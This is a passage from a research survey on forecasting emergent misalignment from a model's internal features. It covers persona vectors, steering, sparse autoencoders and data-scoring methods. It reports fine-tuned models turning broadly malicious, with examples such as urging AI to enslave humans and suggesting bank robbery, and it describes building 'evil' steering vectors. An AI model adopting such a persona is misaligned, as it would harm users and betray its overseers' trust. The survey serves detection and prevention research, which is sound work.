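# Predicting how fine-tuning will generalize from a model's internal features

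## Why fine-tuning surprises, and what a forecast has to state

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset. AI companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt that assistant to particular work, such as legal drafting or programming in one firm's codebase. The dataset usually covers a narrow range of tasks, but training on it changes weights that the model uses for everything, so the model's behavior can also change on questions very different from anything in the data. Developers mostly discover such changes by testing the finished model. Researchers are increasingly trying to forecast them from the numbers that the model computes internally, either before those tests or instead of them.

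Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated the problem vividly in an experiment they circulated in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to do. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When the researchers asked it for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data.

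Training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated sets of wrong advice, each on a single subject such as health, law or car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any one of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct advice about the same subjects did not. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained on bad car advice that, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so someone skimming the data may miss the problem.

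*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Predicting harm in every case would also have been wrong. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Other groups, however, have produced it reliably in much smaller models with other datasets. A forecast would be useful because it is uncertain whether a given fine-tune will go wrong.

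### Training methods, activations and directions

Developers fine-tune in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers. If a rater preferred the shorter of two replies to a complaint, for example, training makes the shorter reply more probable relative to the longer one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way too, by rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, they suspect that training drew on something already present in the model.

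Any of these methods can update all of the model's weights, which is full fine-tuning, or can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. There is little sign that this constraint keeps bad behavior within the training subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how steeply unsafe answers outside the training subject rise with unsafe answers inside it. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 on the paper's transformed scale.

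A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". The activation at "Jordan" comes to combine the first name and surname, and then to include the fact that he plays basketball, which later layers use to predict the next word.

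Interpretability researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions, which are vectors in the space of activations. They measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the projection, the dot product of the activation with the direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If the activation is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for sarcasm is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation as the model runs. Adding three times the sarcasm direction gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose projection is 5. If the direction really represents sarcasm, the model's replies should become sarcastic. Steering therefore tests whether a direction helps cause a behavior, while projection shows only that the two occur together.

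A direction can be built for a concept chosen beforehand, or a researcher can let a sparse autoencoder (SAE) propose a whole dictionary of them. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few out of many learned features,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where almost all of the strengths *f* are zero for any one token. Each learned feature, or latent, has its own direction *d*. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents. They worked out what a latent stood for by looking at the texts that activated it most, and in this way found one for sarcasm in reported speech, another for scathing reviews and another for understatement.

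Beckmann and Butlin point out that a LoRA can learn to add the same vector to the activations on every input. If that vector is a multiple of an existing trait direction, the fine-tune is a case of steering. Real fine-tunes are more complicated. But if training often moves a model along existing directions, someone could look for that movement, or for what in the data would cause it, before the behavior appears.

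### The persona hypothesis

A model trained to write bad code can also start expressing opinions about enslaving humanity. A much-discussed explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of this idea, but does not claim to have originated it. A model that learns to predict huge amounts of text has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to simulate them. Later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

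In its formal version, *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as teaching a distribution over personas and treats each later training example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Personas that would have given the trained answer gain weight, and personas that would not have given it lose weight. In symbols,

P(persona | data) ∝ P(persona) × P(answers | prompts, persona).

An example with invented numbers shows how fast the probabilities can shift. Suppose we assign 95% probability to a careful assistant who leaves a vulnerability in 1% of answers, and 5% to a saboteur who leaves one in half of them. After one vulnerable answer, the saboteur's probability is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or 72%, and after two it passes 99%. Training follows gradients rather than applying Bayes's rule to two hypotheses, so this is an analogy for the outcome and doesn't describe the mechanism.

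Wang and colleagues put the same idea in terms of loss. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss by making the bad advice in the dataset more probable, and it also strengthens the character's other traits. This doesn't explain why a model learns the whole character, since it could also lower its loss by learning only to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues tested that option and found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient.

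The best behavioral evidence for the hypothesis, to my mind's eye of a skeptic, is a change in the prompt.

If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that supplying a vulnerability on request is evidence of obedience, while inserting one unasked is evidence of malice. This result is hard to explain if the flawed code itself causes the misalignment.

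If the hypothesis holds, an observer can ask what sort of character would give the dataset's answers to its prompts, and expect the fine-tuned model to act like that character elsewhere. This works well for some odd cases, such as models that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. One gave the number of US states as 38. If the characters date from pretraining, their directions exist before fine-tuning starts, and a researcher can find them in advance.

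Insecure code fits several characters. *The persona selection model* lists a malicious programmer, a subversive one and a merely sarcastic one, and these would behave differently when a user asks for medical advice. Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets lead to different mixtures of misbehavior. Internal measurements are appealing partly because they might show which character a dataset is strengthening when its text fits more than one.

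Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, making the evidence look better than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the account more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that if fine-tuning switched a model to an evil character, the evil should show up everywhere. Instead, it faded as questions got further from the training data, with distance measured in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is evidence against a wholesale switch of character. It is weaker evidence against the version in *the persona selection model*, which allows the persona to vary with context, though a hypothesis that allows this much variation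 also predicts less.

### Four claims that go by the name of prediction

Papers in this field use "predict" for achievements of very different worth.

A forecast before training uses only the data and the model before fine-tuning. It is the most useful kind of forecast because a developer can repair the dataset before any misaligned model exists. It also needs the strictest evidence, because the forecaster must fix every choice before seeing the outcome. Li and colleagues compute their distances entirely from the model before fine-tuning, as a forecast requires. But for each model they report the layer that gave the best correlation, which nobody can identify until the results are in. They also show that the pattern holds across many layers, so the finding is probably sound, though the reported correlations may overstate its strength.

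An early warning is an internal signal that a developer reads during or after a fine-tune, before behavioral tests show the change. A developer who reads it during the run can avoid wasting the rest of the run. There may well be time to act, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master their target task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early avoids the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Evidence for an early warning has to include when the signal appeared, when the first behavioral test failed, and how often the signal also appears in runs that don't go wrong. Wang and colleagues report a latent that rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their misalignment test still gave 0%. However, they compared separate models trained on different mixtures, so their result shows that the latent can flag a bad mixture,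 but not that it can flag a single run going wrong over time.

Reading a finished model's internal features before running behavioral tests can't save any training, but it can save some of the testing and might catch behavior too rare to appear in sampled answers. To use this method, researchers need a collection of finished models, some good and some bad, and a threshold they set before looking at new models. They also have to run the behavioral tests on that collection, so they save testing only once they have some reason to trust the method.

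Researchers can also explain a failure after fine-tuning, by comparing the damaged model's activations with the original's and finding a feature that changed. This comes too late to prevent the failure in that run, though it may suggest a repair and it supplies candidate signals for later forecasts. The right way to test the explanation is to intervene on the feature. Steering the original model toward it should produce the behavior, and steering the damaged model away from it should remove the behavior. Even a correct explanation can fail as a forecast, for instance if the feature changes only when the behavior does. Wang and colleagues say that theirs was a relatively easy case, since they already knew what misbehavior to look for and had prompts that brought it out.

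### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A forecast must be specific enough that a result could prove it wrong, which "this dataset looks risky" is not. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the forecaster to name the model, the dataset and the failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). The forecaster then gives a probability that fine-tuning this model on this dataset will meaningfully increase that failure. The forecast should also state the training recipe, because early stopping can change the outcome.

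"Meaningfully increase" needs a definition too. For the insecure-code experiment, the press release gives a misalignment rate of 20%, while Beckmann and Butlin give 50%. Such figures are hard to interpret without the questions and the grading rule. Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode and sample 20 answers to each. With that many questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so they also require the rise to exceed a minimum size. They call the questions a proxy for open-ended behavior, so a forecast that is accurate on them may not be accurate for open-ended behavior.

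How to score a forecast depends on the kind of outcome. For outcomes that vary by degree, researchers mostly report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's version measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rank orders. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the learned behavior tended to stay confined to that prompt after training, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about half for the first model and a third for the second.

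The strength of a correlation also depends on whether it is computed from individual questions or group averages. Li and colleagues sorted their test questions by distance, grouped them in bins of up to 20, and correlated the bin averages. The mean Spearman correlation was −0.73. Averaging removes noise, so a forecast for any single question would usually do worse.

Accuracy, the obvious score for yes-or-no outcomes, misleads whenever failures are uncommon. The table shows how four forecasters score on an invented set of 100 fine-tuning runs, 20 of which go wrong, counting any probability above 0.5 as a "yes".

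| Forecaster | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (probability 0) | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for 30 runs, including all 20 bad ones; 0.05 for the rest | 90% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| The same 30 runs at 0.95; the rest at 0.85 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.60 |

AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random bad run above a random good one, with ties counting half. A constant forecast ties every pair, so it gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a bad run counts as 1 and a good run as 0, and lower is better. The constant forecast of 0.2 is off by 0.8 on the 20 bad runs and by 0.2 on the 80 good ones, so its score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A forecaster who knows the base rate can get this score without looking at the datasets.

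The bottom two rows have the same AUROC because they rank the runs identically. They differ in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Two thirds of the 30 runs at 0.6 went wrong, which is close to the stated probability, but none of the 70 runs at 0.85 did. Ranking is enough for a developer who can audit only ten datasets out of a hundred and wants the worst ten. Deciding whether to cancel a particular run requires a calibrated probability.

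Chen and colleagues gave the same four signals to a small statistical model and a large language model. About 22% of their test cases were failures, so always answering "no" would have been right 78% of the time. The two models had similar AUROCs, 0.801 and 0.785, but their Brier scores were 0.134 and 0.206. The language model ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast at the test set's base rate, which would have scored about 0.173.

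### Controls for a fair test

A good score can come from something other than the signal being tested. Activations have thousands of dimensions and fine-tuning shifts them as a whole, so almost any direction will register some change. A strong enough push along an arbitrary direction can also disrupt a model's answers. The score should therefore be compared with the scores of random directions put through the same procedure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) includes a similar control. It compares the overlap between the activations of training and test questions with an overlap computed from random vectors.

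Fine-tuning also causes drift, which is change that occurs regardless of the trait the data targets. A test needs some runs on harmless data, with the same model and recipe, to measure how much the behavior and the signal change from drift alone. Chen and colleagues used six such runs per model to set their minimum effect size. Without this baseline, a signal that detects only that the model was trained can be mistaken for one that detects misalignment.

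The easiest mistake is to choose a feature and score it on the same runs. Suppose a researcher has ten good models, ten bad ones, and 2.1 million latents to choose from. A latent with no connection to misalignment has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten bad models above all ten good ones. If the latents behaved independently, about 11 of them would separate the models perfectly by luck. Wang and colleagues found a latent that perfectly separates misaligned models from aligned ones, but they had ranked their latents partly on those same misaligned models. Luck is an unlikely explanation for their result, because steering with that latent changes behavior and ranking with a single misaligned model put the same latents at the top. But the perfect separation can't be used to estimate how well the latent would do on new runs.

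Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines that predict the rate of bad behavior outside the training subject from the rate inside it. The lines accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of subjects when fitted to all five models together. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median share of variation explained was still 94% for sycophancy but fell to 67% for unsafe advice. Chen and colleagues held out models and datasets at once, which comes closest to the position of a developer with a new model and new data.

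The data also needs checking for accidental patterns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. Evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning let the models again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An internal signal that tracked response length could have predicted the original recovery very well without tracking alignment.

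## Building a direction for a character trait

To forecast whether fine-tuning will make a model more sycophantic or more malicious, a researcher first needs a direction that represents the trait. The usual choice is a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activation when its answers show the trait and when they don't. Researchers introduced the method for chat models in 2025, and most later work follows it with small changes.

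### From a description to a vector

The researcher first describes the trait in ordinary language. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes evil as a malicious drive to hurt people, manipulate them or make them suffer. The researcher then uses this description to write prompts that bring out the trait and a rubric for grading the answers, so any vagueness in the description carries over into the vector.

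Next, the researcher writes pairs of opposed system prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and the questions should leave room for either kind of answer. A common question for evil asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine each of 20 questions with each of five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 prompts per trait.

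Models don't always express the intended character, so a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it does so, and again for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only answers that score above 50 on both. Their vectors changed little when they replaced the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one, where 1 means the two have the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Human raters agreed with the judge about 91% of the time, but the comparison used only pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. Such pairs are easy to tell apart, and agreement could be lower on borderline answers.

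The researcher then records the activations at one layer and averages them over all the tokens of each answer. *SYNC* (2026) justifies averaging on the grounds that a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any single token. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tested this choice on vectors for human values. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the all-token vector raised scores on a values questionnaire by 2.43 points. The gain was 2.10 points with a vector from the first five tokens, 0.96 with one from the last five, and 0.13 with one from five in the middle. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) argues against any fixed rule for choosing tokens, because the best token varies by layer, and uses the model's attention to pick one.

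The last step is a subtraction:

*v* = (1/*n*⁺) Σ *h*(*x*⁺) − (1/*n*⁻) Σ *h*(*x*⁻).

Here *h*(*x*) is the averaged activation for answer *x*, and the two sums run over the *n*⁺ answers that show the trait and the *n*⁻ answers that show its opposite. Suppose the two averages are (1.6, 2.8, 0.5) and (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Their difference is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sarcasm direction from the earlier example. The third entry, which might reflect the subject of the questions, cancels because it is the same in both averages. The vector also includes any other differences between the sets, so if the sarcastic answers are also shorter, it will partly represent brevity.

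A researcher can instead train a vector to change the model's outputs, but this requires a training run for each trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the two approaches at the same level of coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained vectors reached trait scores of 88 to 89, against 50 for the difference of means. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means was slightly ahead, at 75 against 70 to 74. So the difference of means isn't always the best way to steer, but it has an advantage for forecasting because it describes what activations look like when a text shows the trait, which is what a forecaster wants to recognize in training data.

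### Choosing a layer and testing the vector

Each layer gives a different vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that persona directions change gradually through the early layers, shift abruptly at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stay stable through the last layer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses layers 20 and 16 for the same two models. Other papers search for the layer where steering works best, or use one layer about halfway through the model for every trait, as in *Persona Matters* (2026). Any of these methods is acceptable for a forecast if the researcher fixes the layer in advance.

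The standard test of a persona vector is steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace each activation *h* with

*h* + *c* · *μ* · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With *c* = 0.5, they add a vector half as long as the activation itself. The model then answers 20 new questions with no instruction to show the trait, and the judge scores the answers. Too large a *c* makes the text incoherent, so researchers have to report coherence as well.

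The same study also steered the model with two kinds of control vector. The first were random directions of equal length. The second were built from the same answers with their labels randomly swapped, to test whether any split of those answers would raise the trait. Neither control raised the traits appreciably, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger.

A vector that passes the test affects the trait as the judge defines it, which may be narrower than the trait's name suggests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that steering a model against sycophancy raised its rate of warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%, while steering with a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%.

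### When the directions form

The persona hypothesis implies that trait directions form during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints. Because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character named Alex and had the model continue sentences about him.

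Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. The vector for evil was at full strength by about then, whereas the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, which had since gone through supervised, preference-based and reinforcement training. But the direction changed during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. A forecaster should therefore build the vector from the model about to be fine-tuned, even though a vector from an earlier checkpoint may still steer it.

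The directions had formed in that model by 0.22% of pretraining and may have formed earlier, since the method needs coherent text and can't detect them before then. The study covers only four traits and two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The second model, Apertus-8B, had no checkpoint before 1.4% of pretraining, so the study couldn't test the earlier date on it. Apertus-8B was also a partial exception, because evil vectors from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

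### The Assistant axis

Researchers can apply the same subtraction to a whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the ordinary assistant. They defined the Assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

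Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that use a role to extract harmful answers, while steering away made them lose their identity as assistants. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but when steered away, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In models that had only been pretrained, the axis promoted helpful human roles such as therapist and consultant, which is further evidence that chat training builds on characters the model already has.

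Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis predicts harm within a conversation. They opened 2,750 conversations in various roles, measured the first reply's projection onto the axis, and then made 440 harmful requests in each. Replies further from the assistant end preceded more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so the projection accounts for about a quarter of the variation at best. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon complies with harmful requests more often, so a forecaster would also need trait directions to distinguish them. The test involved no fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model could behave differently.

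### Traits the procedure cannot extract

Most studies of persona vectors cover a handful of traits for which steering is known to work. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on two open-weight models. They called a trait a default if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10. It was intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the procedure produced no usable vector. The table gives the number of steerable, default and intractable traits, in that order.

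| Trait group | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician behavior (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic work (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Exaggerated and undesirable styles moved most, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Defaults such as patience and resourcefulness hardly moved, partly because a trait that already scores 95 has little room to rise, so a forecaster would have to look for decreases in those traits. The categories are also approximate, since moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 relabels up to 10 traits per model. Knowledge is harder to steer than disposition. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched prompting for personality traits but scored 51 to prompting's 89 for imitating public figures.

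The most awkward failure was evil in gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write evil answers and so left one side of the subtraction empty. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector in a publicly available fine-tune of the same model that would write them. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 62. Some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning, which identified that the content was becoming harmful and then changed course.

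This workaround is promising for developers of safety-trained models, who may most want to monitor the traits their models refuse to display. But the study didn't test random directions as a control, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. The result is good evidence that the borrowed vector can produce evil text, but weaker evidence that it matches a specific evil direction in the original model.

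### Why a vector that steers well may forecast badly

Steering shows that the model can express the trait when its activations are pushed along a direction. Fine-tuning moves the activations that way only if doing so helps the model fit the training data, which can depend on the training method as well as the data.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions, so the direction has a causal effect. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Low-rank LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data left the rate at 0.3%. The activations moved slightly toward the direction under rank-1 LoRA (a cosine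 of 0.17) and slightly away from it under full fine-tuning (−0.10). A forecast based only on the data and the direction would be the same for both runs, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Good steering also doesn't identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to an activation have little or no effect on later layers. If adding *v*₀ is such a change, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer alike but can give very different projections. Suppose the third entry in the sarcasm example has no effect on later layers. Then (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 1) steer identically, but a training answer with activation (2, 1, 3) projects to 2 on the first and 5 on the second. Steering therefore can't show which vector will rank a dataset correctly.

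In their experiments, vectors built by two methods had nearly the same effect on five traits, even though one pair had a cosine similarity of −0.54. This result is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a more convincing case with evil vectors built from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three vectors raised evil scores, by 10 to 13 points on average, yet no two had a cosine similarity above 0.5.

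Drift is another obstacle. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait, and measured how the average activation moved on neutral prompts. A shared drift direction made up about half the length of each shift. Even after they removed it, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behavior were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. A persona vector represents a trait and its opposite as two ends of one line, but training may not move the model along that line.

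A training answer that projects strongly onto the trait's direction may teach the model nothing new because, as Kowal and colleagues note, the model may already answer that way. A forecaster can account for this with the projection difference, which is the training answer's projection minus that of the model's own answer.

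## Scoring training examples before fine-tuning

A forecaster with a direction for a trait can use it to score each row of a dataset, where a row is a prompt *x* and a training answer *y*. The average score is a forecast for the whole dataset, and the ranking shows which rows to inspect or delete. To test the scores, the forecaster can delete the top-ranked rows and retrain. If the scores are sound, this should reduce the trait more than deleting the same number of rows at random.

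The simplest score is the vector filter, the projection of the training answer's average activation, *a*(*x*, *y*), onto the trait direction:

vector filter = *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*).

Projection difference, introduced above, subtracts the projection of the model's own answer, *y*′, to the same prompt:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].

Both scores need only the data and the original model, so both can be used to forecast before training. But they can disagree. The table shows the scores for two invented rows, using the sarcasm direction from earlier, *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

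| Row | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | 3.6 | 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 2.5, 1) | 4.2 | 4.2 − 3.8 = 0.4 |

The vector filter ranks row 2 first because its training answer is the more sarcastic of the two. But suppose the prompt in row 2 asks for a mock award speech for a lazy roommate. The model's own speech projects to 3.8, so it is already almost as sarcastic as the training answer, and training on the row would change the model little. If row 1 asks when the library opens, the model's own answer is fairly plain, while the training answer is sarcastic. Training on row 1 pushes the model to be sarcastic where it currently isn't, which is the change a forecaster wants to find.

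### From Concept Influence to the cheap scores

Kowal and colleagues introduced a third score, Concept Influence, which estimates what training on a row does to the model's weights. It extends influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let *θ* stand for the weights and *L*(*x*, *y*) for the loss on the row. Raising the row's importance by a small amount *ε* changes the trained weights by about

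−*ε* *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *y*).

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Concept Influence is the effect of this change on the trait's projection when the model processes a test prompt:

Concept Influence = −∇(*v* · *a*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *y*).

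With this sign, a positive score means that the row strengthens the trait.

An ordinary influence function uses the loss on one test answer instead of the projection used by Concept Influence, so its scores also depend on parts of the answer unrelated to the concept. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model gave advice on violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

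For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest approximation, *H* ≈ *I*, replaces it with the identity matrix, which leaves

−∇(*v* · *a*_test)ᵀ ∇*L*(*x*, *y*).

This approximation ignores the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 along one direction in weight space and 0.1 along another, and a row's gradient has size 1 along both. With the Hessian, the weights move by 0.1 along the sharply curved direction and by 10 along the flat one. Without it, they move by 1 along each. High curvature means that moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The approximation therefore overestimates the effect of rows whose gradients lie mostly along sharply curved directions and underestimates the effect of rows whose gradients lie mostly along flat ones.

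The two remaining gradients both pass through the activations at the layer where the researcher built *v*. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights, and let *g* be the gradient of the row's loss with respect to the activation. By the chain rule, the score becomes

−*v*ᵀ *M* *g*, where *M* = *J*_test *J*_trainᵀ.

The matrix *M* describes how a weight change that shifts the activation on the training prompt also shifts it on the test prompt. Kowal and colleagues then set *M* = *I*, which leaves −*v* · *g*. This assumes that any shift the model learns on one prompt carries over to every other prompt at full strength and in the same direction. That is a drastic assumption for predicting generalization, because *M* is the term that represents it. For example, whether training on insecure code changes a model's advice about marriage depends on how far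 the two tasks share weights, but the simplified score doesn't depend on that overlap.

One more substitution gives projection difference. The vector −*g* points in the direction the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace it with *a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′), reasoning that a large gradient goes with a large gap between the training answer and the model's own. They call this relation approximate, and it is the weakest step in the argument, because two answers can also differ in length or style in ways that have little to do with the trait. Dropping *a*(*x*, *y*′) gives the vector filter.

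Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested a score that stops after the approximation *H* ≈ *I*. It ignores curvature but compares the gradients of the training example and the test answer, so it keeps the information in *M*. They scored 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, all from the original emergent misalignment research, by how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The score separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model, not far above chance, so keeping *M* doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Both models had already been fine-tuned on insecure code and supplied the misaligned answers, so the experiment explains a failure after it has happened.

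A gradient score can be used before training if the test answers come from another source. Reddy and colleagues also scored all 939,343 rows of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, by their alignment with a published collection of unsafe answers. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of rows before training reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreaking attack, by up to 22%. Filtering with a language model that read the rows helped less. The rows removed by gradient score included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

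### Deleting rows and training again

To compare the scores, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the rows were sound and half were flawed. The flawed rows contained extreme opinions backed by invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or mistakes in school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, using LoRA and one pass through the data. They then ranked the rows by each score, deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, trained again, and had a language model judge how evil or sycophantic the retrained model was.

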